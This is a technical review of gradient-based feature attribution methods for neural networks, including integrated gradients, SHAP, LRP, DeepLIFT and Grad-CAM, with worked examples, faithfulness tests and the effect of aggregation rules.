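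Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) object in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* that black pixels can't receive credit under a black baseline, because x(i) − x′(i) is zero for them however much the network relies on them. Koenen and Wright (2023) add in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* that a zero input may lie outside the data distribution, and that adding a constant to the inputs can change the scores. For example, an engineer could convert a network's temperature input from Celsius to kelvin and adjust the biases to keep every prediction the same. A zero baseline would then mean absolute zero instead of the freezing point of water, and the temperature's score would change.

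### SHAP values and expected gradients

Integrated gradients move all the features from the baseline to the example together. SHAP values switch them one at a time, in every possible order. A feature's SHAP value is the average change in output when its turn comes:

SHAP(i) = sum over S of |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here S runs over every subset of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and d is the total number of features. The factor in front is the fraction of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The term v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present.

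We must also choose what "present" means. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes Baseline Shapley, which takes the features in S from the example and the others from a single baseline. Random Baseline Shapley averages the result over many baselines drawn from a distribution. It breaks the dependence between features, as does the variant Chen and colleagues found true to the model.

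SHAP values and integrated gradients can differ even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on the smaller of two features, min(x1, x2), at (1, 3) with a zero baseline. On the straight line from the baseline to the example, x1 is always the smaller feature, so integrated gradients give (1, 0). SHAP values instead average over the orders in which the features can be switched from their baseline values to their actual ones. Whichever feature is switched first leaves the output at 0, and switching the other raises it to 1. Each feature comes second in half of the orders, so the SHAP values are (0.5, 0.5). Integrated gradients reflect which feature limits the output along the line, while SHAP values reflect that the output needs both features. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

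Exact SHAP values are expensive. With 20 features there are already more than a million subsets, and Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond that. Erion and colleagues proposed a cheaper method called expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over baselines drawn from the training data:

EG(i) = average of (x(i) − x′(i)) · ∂f/∂x(i), with the slope taken at x′ + α · (x − x′)

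The method averages over random training examples x′ and random values of α between 0 and 1. Each draw needs only one gradient, because the method samples the baseline x′ and the point on the line together. The scores sum to the difference between the example's output and the average output over the baselines. A black pixel can now receive credit, because most baselines are not black at that position.

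For the example network, let the four samples serve as the baselines. Their average output is 3.

| Sample | Expected gradients | Sum | Output minus 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0, −1) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | (0.5, 0, −1) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| C | (−0.5, 0, −1) | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| D | (−0.5, 0, 3) | 2.5 | 2.5 |

In sample A, x3 has a score of −1 even though its slope there is zero and h4 is inactive. The score is −1 because x3 contributes 0 to A's output, compared with an average of 1 across the four samples. The score for x2 is zero in every sample because x2 never varies. Interpreting these scores as contributions relative to zero would be wrong for both features.

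The expected gradients in the table equal the SHAP values exactly, but only because the features of the example network don't interact. Koenen and Wright say expected gradients approximate SHAP values, and Sarpong and Commey describe them as a sampling estimate of SHAP values. But when features interact, the two can differ no matter how many samples are drawn. For example, with zero as the only baseline, expected gradients for min(x1, x2) converge to the integrated gradients, (1, 0), while the SHAP values are (0.5, 0.5).

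The method is often called GradientSHAP in software. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* warns that it can explain the wrong difference when used to compare two forecasts. If the earlier run is the only baseline, the method estimates integrated gradients and explains the change between the runs. With a wider set of baselines, it explains the gap between the later run and an average reference forecast.

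### Averaging over noise

SmoothGrad also takes an average, but of plain gradients at slightly altered copies of the example:

SmoothGrad(i) = average of ∂f/∂x(i) at x + ε, where ε is random noise with standard deviation σ

Koenen and Wright explain that a network's gradients can fluctuate abruptly, and that averaging them shows the network's typical behaviour in a larger neighbourhood. SmoothGrad's averaged gradients still measure sensitivity, so the scores need not sum to any change in output.

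The analyst has to choose how much noise to add. With σ = 1, x3 stays above 3 in about 84 per cent of the noisy copies of sample D, and the SmoothGrad scores are about (−0.68, 0.42, 3.37). In sample A, where x3 is 0, the score for x3 is about 0.005 with σ = 1 but 0.63 with σ = 3. The larger score correctly indicates that x3 affects the output somewhere in the wider neighbourhood, although a small change to x3 at A itself would not change it.

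Sarpong and Commey point out that the signed average is the exact gradient of the network's output smoothed by the noise. Some versions average the absolute slopes instead, which does not give the gradient of any smoothed model. For x1 in sample D, the absolute version gives 1 instead of −0.68, because the slope is always either 1 or −1.

SmoothGrad and expected gradients both produce scores for a single example. SmoothGrad averages over slightly altered copies of that example, and expected gradients averages over the baselines it is compared with. Averaging across examples differs because it merges the scores for several predictions into one set.

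### Modified backward passes: LRP and DeepLIFT

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output and divides it among the units in the layer below, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the features. The amount that each unit receives is its relevance. Under the basic rule, LRP-0, hidden unit j passes this amount to feature i:

relevance from j to i = x(i) · w(i, j) / z(j) · relevance(j)

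Here z(j) is the total input to unit j, including its bias. A common variant, ε-LRP, adds a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by a value close to zero.

In sample D, h4 adds 4 to the output, so its relevance is 4. It receives 4 from x3 and −3 from the bias, for a total of 1. The rule gives x3 a score of 4/1 · 4 = 16, and the bias absorbs −12. Gradient × input gives x3 the same score. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* proves that the two methods agree whenever all the activation functions are ReLUs and ε is negligible. It shows that LRP amounts to a backward pass that replaces each activation function's slope with its output divided by its input, and these two numbers are equal for a ReLU.

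Sarpong and Commey state the same result only for networks without biases, because their version of the rule leaves the bias out of z(j). In that version, x3 receives 4/4 · 4 = 4, and the scores for D sum to 5.5. Two methods called LRP can therefore give the same feature a score of 16 or 4, depending on whether z(j) includes the bias.

LRP-0 has the saturation problem in Sundararajan and colleagues' own example, although they credit LRP with avoiding it. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, LRP-0 equals gradient × input, which is 0. Leaving out the bias doesn't help, because the rule then divides zero by zero at the output.

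LRP-0 has a different problem with activation functions that are not zero at zero. A logistic unit whose total input is 0.01 has an output of about 0.5, so the ratio of output to input is about 50, whereas the true slope is about 0.25. In such networks, LRP can concentrate most of the attribution on a few features for no good reason.

DeepLIFT, in its "Rescale" form, uses a ratio of changes from a baseline instead. If g is the activation function and z′(j) is the total entering unit j when the input is the baseline, DeepLIFT replaces the slope with

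(g(z(j)) − g(z′(j))) / (z(j) − z′(j))

and multiplies the final result by x(i) − x′(i). As Koenen and Wright explain, the bias cancels in the subtraction. For h4 in sample D with a zero baseline, the total rises from −3 to 1 and the output from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1/4. The score for x3 is 4 · 1/4 · 4 = 4. In the saturated example, DeepLIFT gives 1, the same as integrated gradients.

With one hidden layer and a linear output, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients always agree, because the ratio is exactly the unit's average slope along the straight line. In deeper networks they can differ, since the average of a product of slopes is not generally the product of their averages. These are the main cases in which the methods give the same scores, assuming a zero baseline and LRP-0 with the bias in z(j):

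| Network | Methods that agree |
|---|---|
| Linear | Gradient × input, LRP-0, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients |
| ReLU units, with biases | Gradient × input and LRP-0 |
| ReLU units, no biases | Gradient × input, LRP-0, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients |
| One hidden layer, linear output | DeepLIFT and integrated gradients |

All four methods agree in a ReLU network without biases. Multiplying the input by a positive number doesn't change which units are active, so the slopes are constant along the line from zero to the example. Sarpong and Commey list gradient × input as complete only for linear models, but it is complete for these networks too. Koenen and Wright state that DeepLIFT equals gradient × input for activation functions that are zero at zero, but they don't require the absence of biases. That requirement is necessary, because in sample D x3 gets 4 from one method and 16 from the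 other.

DeepLIFT also depends on how a network computes its function. These two networks have the same output for every input:

- ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))
- ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

At (3, 1) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients give (1.5, −0.5) for both networks. DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first and (2, −1) for the second. LRP gives the same scores as DeepLIFT if the bias is left out of z(j). Sundararajan and colleagues use a pair of equivalent networks to argue that DeepLIFT and LRP scores reflect unimportant details of the implementation. This is a good objection when the scores are meant to explain the network's behaviour rather than its internal computation.

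DeepSHAP extends DeepLIFT by averaging its scores over many baselines. Koenen and Wright apply it to a network that predicts daily bicycle rentals. For one cold day, the network predicted 2,994 rentals and the scores summed to −1,416, which is that prediction minus the average prediction over the reference days.

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass more drastically. At each ReLU, it passes a signal back only if the unit is active and the signal is positive. Wang and colleagues note that it therefore cannot identify features with a negative influence on the output. Grad-CAM, another method for image networks, stops at the last convolutional layer, whose units form coarse maps of the picture. It averages the gradient over each map, uses these averages to weight the maps, adds the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. The result highlights regions of the image instead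 of dividing the output among individual pixels.

### Which variants researchers use on transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain attention layers, which multiply information from one part of a text by weights calculated from other parts. DeepLIFT is a poor fit for transformers because it can lose completeness when a network multiplies units together. Much of the recent work uses LRP with special rules for each type of layer. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes these rules and notes that early versions applied them only inside the attention blocks. In the fuller version, an activation function passes its relevance back unchanged.

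A popular form is AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024. People use it partly because it is fast. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes the method as the input times a modified gradient, which takes one backward pass, while integrated gradients need dozens or hundreds. The difference is important for long texts. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied why language models choose wrong tokens (words or word pieces), and the inputs in one of their benchmarks averaged more than 12,000 tokens. They attributed the difference between the model's scores for the wrong token and for a better alternative, which removes whatever supports both equally. Each token enters the model as a long list of numbers, so they added up the relevance of those numbers to get one score per token.

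*Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) gives another reason: gradients may shrink or explode as they pass through many layers, whereas LRP preserves total relevance. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that AttnLRP relaxes strict conservation, so this argument holds only approximately for it. They chose AttnLRP mainly because it had been more faithful than the alternatives in earlier tests. In their own comparison, it located the decisive tokens better than the plain gradient did.

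Researchers also use modified gradients to score a model's internal components. Activation patching measures a component's effect most directly, by replacing its activation with the one from a different prompt and recording how the output changes. This requires a separate run for each component, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients instead. *RelP* (2025) replaces the ordinary gradients in that estimate with LRP coefficients, which brought the estimates closer to the patching results in models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma2 families.

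## Do gradient-based scores track what the network uses on one example?

Software can compute a gradient exactly, but a score based on it may not match what the network uses. The scores for the example network can be checked against its formula, but this isn't possible for an image classifier with millions of weights, so researchers have devised indirect tests. Each test relies on an assumption about how a faithful score should behave, and most of these assumptions fail in some cases.

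### Removing the features with the highest scores

If a network relies on certain pixels, removing them should change its output. The deletion test masks the highest-scoring pixel of an image, then the two highest, and so on, recording the output for the predicted class each time. A low average output means the ranking put important pixels first. *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) compares this test with several related ones, including insertion and Sensitivity-n. Insertion adds pixels back to a masked image. Sensitivity-n removes random sets of n pixels and correlates the changes in output with the sums of the removed pixels' scores.

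These tests barely check the size of the scores. In sample D of the example network, setting x3, x1 or x2 to zero lowers the output by 4, 1 or 0.5, respectively. Integrated gradients match these numbers exactly, while gradient × input gives x3 a score of 16. Both methods rank the features correctly, so both pass the deletion test. Sensitivity-n with n = 1 hardly separates them either, because the gradient × input scores have a 0.99 correlation with the true changes.

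More seriously, a masked image may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. Gevaert and colleagues consider masking with the average colour, which doesn't change pixels that already have that colour; with random values, which add sharp artefacts; and with a blurred copy of the image, which can leave an object's shape visible. They mask at most 15 per cent of the pixels in the deletion test to limit these problems.

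In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) measured how much unfamiliar inputs distort these removal tests. They set an image network's weights by hand, so they knew which pixels it used and could rank attribution methods by accuracy. They then compared this ranking with the rankings from the removal tests. Unfamiliar colours had no effect in one version of the network but caused unpredictable outputs in the other, as they might in a trained network.

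| Test | Rank correlation with the true ranking, unfamiliar colours have no effect | Unfamiliar colours change the output |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The insertion test barely distinguished accurate methods from inaccurate ones when responses were unpredictable. Even without such responses, its results agreed only moderately with the truth.

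Remove and retrain, or ROAR, is meant to solve this problem by training a new network on the masked images. Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, masked the top-scoring pixels of every image and retrained the network five times for each combination of method and fraction of pixels removed. If accuracy falls, the removed pixels carried information that the remaining ones could not replace.

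Gradient-based methods have often done badly on remove-and-retrain (ROAR). In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), networks retrained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, kept their original accuracy until 70 per cent of the pixels were removed using integrated gradients, DeepSHAP or guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM, which produces smooth maps, did much better. Smoothing the maps from the paper's own method improved its result to about the level of Grad-CAM's. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a persistent bias related to blurriness in ROAR. A method may therefore score better on ROAR merely by producing blurrier maps.

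Gevaert and colleagues leave ROAR out of their comparison because it evaluates the information in the data instead of the original network. A retrained network can switch to other features, and the position of the mask can reveal the answer. Both problems occur in the example network. Removing each sample's top feature under integrated gradients turns A, B and C into (0, 1, 0) and D into (−1, 1, 0). A retrained network could still output 5.5 for D, since D is now the only sample with a nonzero x1, even though the feature removed from D, x3, contributed 4 of the original 5.5. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that if several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

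### Randomising the weights

Another approach is to change the network and keep the image fixed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) starts from a linear model, w1 · x1 + w2 · x2, whose gradient is (w1, w2). Replacing the weights with random numbers therefore changes the gradient. If an attribution stays the same when the weights are replaced, it cannot depend on what the network learned.

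One test for deep networks randomised all the weights, either at once or layer by layer, and also randomised single layers while keeping the others fixed. A second test compared a normally trained network with one trained on shuffled labels. Wang and colleagues recount that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly depended on the weights or the labels. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and all the tested methods that leave the backward pass unmodified did respond to the weights. For integrated gradients on an Inception image network, randomising only the last layer brought the rank correlation between the old and new maps close to zero.

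Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later showed in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the result depends on the task. They built images that each contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, then compared the saliency maps from these networks with those from a random network. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both passed the test. They concluded that the test gave no reason to prefer either method.

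Gevaert and colleagues describe two further criticisms. Binder and colleagues showed that channels with high activations can keep contributing strongly to the output after partial randomisation, so a faithful map may change less than expected. Hedström and colleagues showed that uncorrelated noise gets the best possible result on the test's similarity measures, so the test may favour methods with noisy maps. Multiplying a gradient by the input can also keep two maps similar, because zero-valued pixels get a score of zero whatever the weights are.

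These criticisms are all compatible with the claim that a useful attribution must depend on the weights. But passing the test is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a program that seeded a random number generator with the network's weights and gave each pixel one of the resulting numbers would pass easily.

### Planting a signal in the data

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether pixels with larger gradients matter more for a prediction. They first extended ROAR with a measure called DiffROAR:

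DiffROAR = accuracy after retraining on the top k per cent of pixels − accuracy after retraining on the bottom k per cent

A positive value means that the high-gradient pixels carry more usable information, and random scores give zero on average. The results are averages over five runs.

DiffROAR was positive for a small network trained on photographs of house numbers, but the gradient did no better than random scores for a small network trained on pictures of clothing. DiffROAR was negative for larger networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet whenever k was below 40 per cent, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more informative than those with the largest.

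Adversarially trained networks gave the opposite result. Adversarial training fits a network to examples altered slightly to cause as much error as possible, which makes the network less sensitive to such changes. DiffROAR was positive for these networks at nearly every level in all four datasets, and it rose when training allowed larger alterations.

DiffROAR still has ROAR's weakness of evaluating retrained networks, so Shah and colleagues also built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the informative part of each image is known. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in either the top or bottom half, chosen at random, and a meaningless square pattern in the other half. Networks trained on these images reached 99.99 per cent accuracy, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed their predictions. Yet the gradients of normally trained networks highlighted the pattern as well as the digit,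 while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image highlights places where the digit appears in other images. To check this, they trained normal networks on images with the digit always at the top, and the gradients no longer highlighted the pattern. They also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified version of the problem, where each example has many blocks of features and the signal is in one block from the first half. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, there is a classifier with the largest possible margin between the classes whose gradient is equally large in every block of the first half and zero in the rest.

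A ten-feature version makes the reason clear. One of the first five features is 1 or −1, the others are all 0, and the label is the sign of the nonzero feature. The network

f = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5

classifies every example correctly. Its slope is 1 in all five features, including the four that are zero. These slopes are true, since raising any of the five features would raise the output. They measure sensitivity correctly but do not show which feature produced this particular output. Multiplying the gradient by the input would give the right answer here. It need not do so in BlockMNIST, where the meaningless pattern contains nonzero pixels.

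Shah and colleagues leave open how adversarial training prevents leakage, but the same example suggests an explanation. They let the attack change each feature by up to 0.35. Lowering all five features by 0.35 lowers f by 1.75, enough to change the sign of an output of 1. A network that doesn't respond to values between −0.35 and 0.35 resists this attack. Its gradient is then nonzero only for the feature that carries the signal, because the other four are zero. Adversarial training thus makes the gradient a better guide to contribution by changing the network, so the improvement doesn't apply to a network already trained in the ordinary way.

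### Building the answer into the network

A network does not necessarily use every signal planted in its data. Zhang and colleagues trained a network to distinguish two images, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge. The network scored 100 per cent on the full images and on the edge objects alone, but 50 per cent, no better than guessing, on the central objects alone. An attribution that gave the central objects no credit would have been faithful, but it would have failed a test based on the designed data.

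This is why they set the weights by hand. Their main network identifies the most common of several target colours in an image. It detects each target colour, counts its pixels and uses the counts as the class scores. The network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, similar in scale to a small trained image network. Every pixel of a target colour counts equally, and pixels of the other target colours count against the predicted class.

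Integrated gradients passed the test when the baseline was the actual background colour, a dark grey (RGB 20, 20, 20). They failed with a black baseline, although black is a common default and differs little from the grey. DeepSHAP located the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign, even though it is meant to separate positive from negative contributions. Grad-CAM identified the pixels that supported a class when its output was compared with a suitably blurred version of the correct answer.

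If the network responds unpredictably to black, changing the background from black to grey can change the output, so the integrated gradients scores may be correct for that comparison. The colour detectors are also unusually abrupt, responding only when each colour value is within one unit of its target. For a target value of 255 and a baseline of 20, the whole response occurs in the last 1/235 of the path, where an approximation with too few steps would miss it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one. They use the test to expose unfaithful methods and do not treat a pass as proof of faithfulness.

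*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) tests attribution methods on trained networks with some connections cut. Its DiFull test arranges four photographs in a two-by-two grid and gives each its own classifier. The score for the top-left photograph cannot depend on the other three, so any credit assigned to them is wrong. The bottom-right photograph shows the same class of object as the top-left one, which makes the test harder for methods that respond to the class wherever it appears.

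The plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients were almost perfect because the gradients for the disconnected photographs are zero. Grad-CAM assigned attribution to the bottom-right photograph because it applies one averaged gradient to each whole feature map, so it can't separate a relevant object from an irrelevant one that activates the same map. LRP also did well, but Rao and colleagues point out that one could construct an equivalent network in which relevance flows through the disconnected regions.

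DiFull is an easy test for gradients because it only checks that features with no connection to the output being explained get no credit. In a related test, GridPG, the network processes the whole grid, and the attribution should fall on the photograph of the chosen class. Positive scores from most gradient-based methods were almost as likely to fall outside that photograph as inside it. The same methods did much better when Rao and colleagues applied them to the last convolutional layer. Integrated gradients and gradient × input were comparable to Grad-CAM there, so part of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage comes from explaining only the network's final layers.

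A low GridPG score alone does not show that an attribution is unfaithful. In one grid with two breeds of dog, features of one dog raised the class score for the other, so an attribution that highlighted both could have been correct. LRP scored highest on GridPG, but its score depended heavily on the propagation rule. The version that did best passes back only positive contributions, and GridPG counts only positive attributions.

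### Retraining from other random seeds

In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) trained 30 image networks with the same architecture and data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. The networks' accuracies ranged from 87.4 to 89.1 per cent. For each image, they divided the size of the average attribution map by the size of the variation between networks. A ratio below 1 means the variation was larger than the average.

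| Method | Average ratio over 30 networks |
|---|---|
| Top-layer Grad-CAM | 2.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.65 |
| Plain gradient | 0.59 |
| SHAP | 0.39 |

For some images, the gradient maps from two networks barely overlapped. The maps varied more between deeper networks and less between wider ones, and removing the nonlinear activations sharply reduced the variation. Keeping the starting weights fixed reduced the differences but did not eliminate them.

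These networks may use different features despite their similar accuracy, like the bus-survey networks that de Oña and Garrido retrained, so the variation does not prove that any of the maps is unfaithful. Woerl and colleagues suggest that SHAP may vary so much because it is specific to the features each network uses. Stability does not prove faithfulness either, because a method could return the same map for every network regardless of the features each one uses.

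The experiment is a greater concern for scientists who use one network to learn about the world. Woerl and colleagues recommend averaging the maps over many networks, and calculate that using 30 networks raises the ratio by a factor of about 5.5, the square root of 30. The averaged map describes what such networks tend to use rather than what any one of them uses.

### Adding the same function to every logit

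Classifiers usually compute one number per class, called a logit, and turn the logits z1, z2 and so on into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / (exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + …)

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, observe that the amount can be any function of the input. The gradient of each logit then changes by the gradient of that function, while the probabilities stay the same for every input.

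Suppose a classifier with inputs x1 and x2 has the logits x1 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". The gradient of the cat logit is (1, 0). Adding 100 · x2 to both logits changes that gradient to (1, 100), although x2 still has no effect on the probabilities. An attribution based on the cat logit would give x2 a much higher score than x1.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a change to VGG19, an image classifier, that left its probabilities the same but made Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits always highlight the upper left corner. Maps computed from the probabilities did not change. According to the paper, DeepLIFT and LRP have the same weakness.

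The argument requires a classifier whose outputs depend only on differences between logits, and a network that can compute the added function. It doesn't apply to a network with a single numerical output, such as the example network. It also shows only that such shifts are possible. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't directly discourage these shifts, but it doesn't favor misleading ones either. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the gradients of trained networks look meaningful because the logits implicitly model how the data are distributed, which is different from how the network separates the classes.

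A simple way to avoid the problem is to explain the difference between two logits, as Tan and colleagues did for language models. In the example, this difference equals x1 both before and after the change. Explaining a probability also avoids the problem, but Woerl and colleagues show that its gradient approaches zero when the network is nearly certain, so the scores become tiny for the most confident predictions.

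### The impossibility theorem

Besides being complete, integrated gradients and SHAP are linear, which means that the attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that any method with both properties can do no better than random guessing at some questions about a model's behaviour.

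The idea is easiest to see with a single feature. Take these two networks, with a baseline of 0 and an example at x = 2:

- f = ReLU(x)
- g = 2 · ReLU(x) − 4 · ReLU(x − 1.5)

The functions f and g both output 0 at the baseline and 2 at the example, x = 2, so every complete method gives x a score of 2 in both. But g rises to 3 at x = 1.5 and then falls. Raising x slightly from 2 increases the output of f and decreases the output of g. A user therefore can't infer from the score which way the output will move when x changes slightly.

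The theorem extends this failure to networks with many features. It assumes that the class of models is rich enough to include models with the same attribution but different behaviour, a condition that neural networks easily meet. Linear models avoid the problem because dividing a feature's contribution by its distance from the baseline gives the exact slope. The theorem rules out a guarantee for the whole class of models, but attribution may still succeed on a particular trained network.

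Bilodeau and colleagues chose tasks for which people use integrated gradients, such as finding spurious features and advising a rejected applicant on what to change. A defender could fairly object that the method was meant to measure a contribution, not to predict the effect of a small change. The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it, and it directly measures the effect of a slight change. For other questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task and evaluating the model repeatedly. For example, evaluating g at 2 and 2.1 gives outputs of 2 and 1.8, which shows without any attribution that this increase in the input lowers the output.

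### Whether the tests agree

Gevaert and colleagues applied many tests to 14 attribution methods on eight image datasets. Most of the tests correlated weakly with one another. Changing how a test masked pixels usually affected the results less than switching to a different test. On ImageNet, for example, deletion results with constant and blurred masks had a correlation of 0.87. The methods' rankings also changed between datasets, so a method that does well on photographs of animals may do badly on street numbers.

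The tests may disagree because some are noisy, as the experiments with unfamiliar colours show. But Shanklin and colleagues show that tests can disagree even when every measurement is correct. They compare eight criteria for faithfulness and work through a model with four features, all equal to 1 at the example and 0 at the baseline. The model's score at the example is 20. Removing each feature on its own lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1.

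They compare three explanations by three criteria:

- Infidelity is the average squared difference between each feature's attribution and the drop in score when that feature alone is removed. Lower is better.
- Sufficiency is the drop in score when only the two highest-ranked features remain. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness is the drop in score when those two features are removed. Higher is better.

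| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does better on one criterion. The attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) exactly matches the drop in score from removing each feature alone, but keeping only its top two features leaves a score of 1 out of 20. Removing feature 3 alone lowers the score by 2, and removing feature 4 alone lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19 because each can largely make up for the loss of the other.

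The reversals depend on such interactions. In sample D of the example network, where the features don't interact and all contributions are positive relative to zero, the attribution (1, 0.5, 4) is the best possible by all three criteria. Trained networks have many interactions, so the choice of criterion can determine which explanation scores best. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the criterion should match the claim the explanation is used to support. Sufficiency suits a claim that certain features were enough for a decision, and comprehensiveness suits a claim that the decision depended on them.

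### Training a model so that its attributions predict interventions

The tests so far all used networks trained without regard to attribution. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, instead trained a language model so that removal would be a fair test. They require an attribution to predict the effect of an intervention within a stated tolerance, and the model to be trained for that kind of intervention. They argue that gradients do not guarantee the first condition, because a slope may not predict the effect of a large change. Replacing words with zeros or random tokens breaks the second condition.

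Steerling-8B is an eight-billion-parameter model trained to restore tokens that have been replaced by a special marker. This training makes the marker a familiar way to represent a missing token. A token's attribution is the drop in the output's logit when the marker replaces that token. Another part of the model expresses each logit as an exact sum of contributions from human-readable concepts plus a remainder, which also makes it possible to intervene on those concepts.

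The loss in ability appears modest. Steerling-8B scored within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

This addresses the problem of unfamiliar inputs but leaves other problems. A token's score is defined as the effect of masking that token, so the two necessarily agree for single tokens. The scores of two tokens need not add up to the effect of masking both, for the same reason that the scores didn't add up for x1 · x2. The score also uses a single logit, so adding the same function to every logit could change the score without changing the model's predictions. The method computes scores by running the model again without a token, so its success would not show that gradients are faithful in ordinary language models.

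### Which score suits which question

Much of the evidence against the plain gradient comes from using it to measure contribution. The gradient is by definition a correct measure of sensitivity wherever it exists, including in BlockMNIST. The other scores are correct only under additional conditions.

| Question about one example | Suitable score | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| How does the output respond to a slight change in a feature? | Plain gradient | For a classifier, use the difference between two logits |
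| How much does each feature contribute relative to a baseline? | Integrated gradients or SHAP values | The baseline must fit the question, and the two methods may divide interactions differently |
| What happens when certain features are removed or replaced? | The measured change from running the network again | The altered input must be one the network can handle |
| Which part of an image supports a class? | Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer | The answer is coarse and may include an irrelevant object of the same class |

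To measure contribution, gradient × input can replace integrated gradients with less compute in networks where the two agree, but elsewhere it can be badly wrong, as in sample D. DeepLIFT and LRP can also measure contribution, but an analyst has to state the rule used and check the scores against the effect of actually removing some features, since networks that compute the same function can receive different scores. SmoothGrad suits an analyst who wants the typical slope in a neighbourhood of the input and can justify the neighbourhood's size.

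Guided backpropagation is the hardest to recommend. Its failure in the original randomisation test is no longer decisive, but it discards negative signals at every ReLU, so its scores can be neither slopes of the output nor shares of it. In sample D it gives the same scores as the gradient because all the output weights are positive. If the output weight of h2 were −1 instead of 1, it would discard the negative signal and give x1 a score of zero, although the slope in x1 would be 1.

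## How does the aggregation rule change the result?

The choice of aggregation rule can reverse the ranking of a network's features even when every local score is correct. If s(1), s(2), …, s(n) are one feature's scores on n examples, the common rules are:

- Signed mean: (s(1) + … + s(n)) / n
- Mean absolute value: (|s(1)| + … + |s(n)|) / n
- Root mean square: √((s(1)² + … + s(n)²) / n)
- Maximum: the largest |s(k)|
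- Average rank: rank the features by absolute score within each example, with 1 for the highest, then average each feature's ranks

### What each rule keeps and loses

In the example network, the slopes in x1 for samples A to D are 1, −1, 1 and −1. The slope in x2 is always 0.5, and the slopes in x3 are 0, 0, 0 and 4. The last two rows of the table aggregate contributions instead of slopes.

| Aggregated score | x1 | x2 | x3 | Ranked first |
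|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean gradient | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | x3 |
| Mean absolute gradient | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | x1 and x3 |
| Root mean square gradient | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | x3 |
| Maximum absolute gradient | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | x3 |
| Average rank by absolute gradient | 1.25 | 2.25 | 2.5 | x1 |
| Mean integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | x1 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value, the four samples as baselines | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | x3 |

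The signed mean keeps the direction of an effect, but opposite slopes cancel. It ranks x1 last with a score of zero, although x1 affects the output in every sample. The score is correct in the sense that a slight increase in x1 across all four samples would leave the average output unchanged, but it is misleading as a measure of how much the network uses x1.

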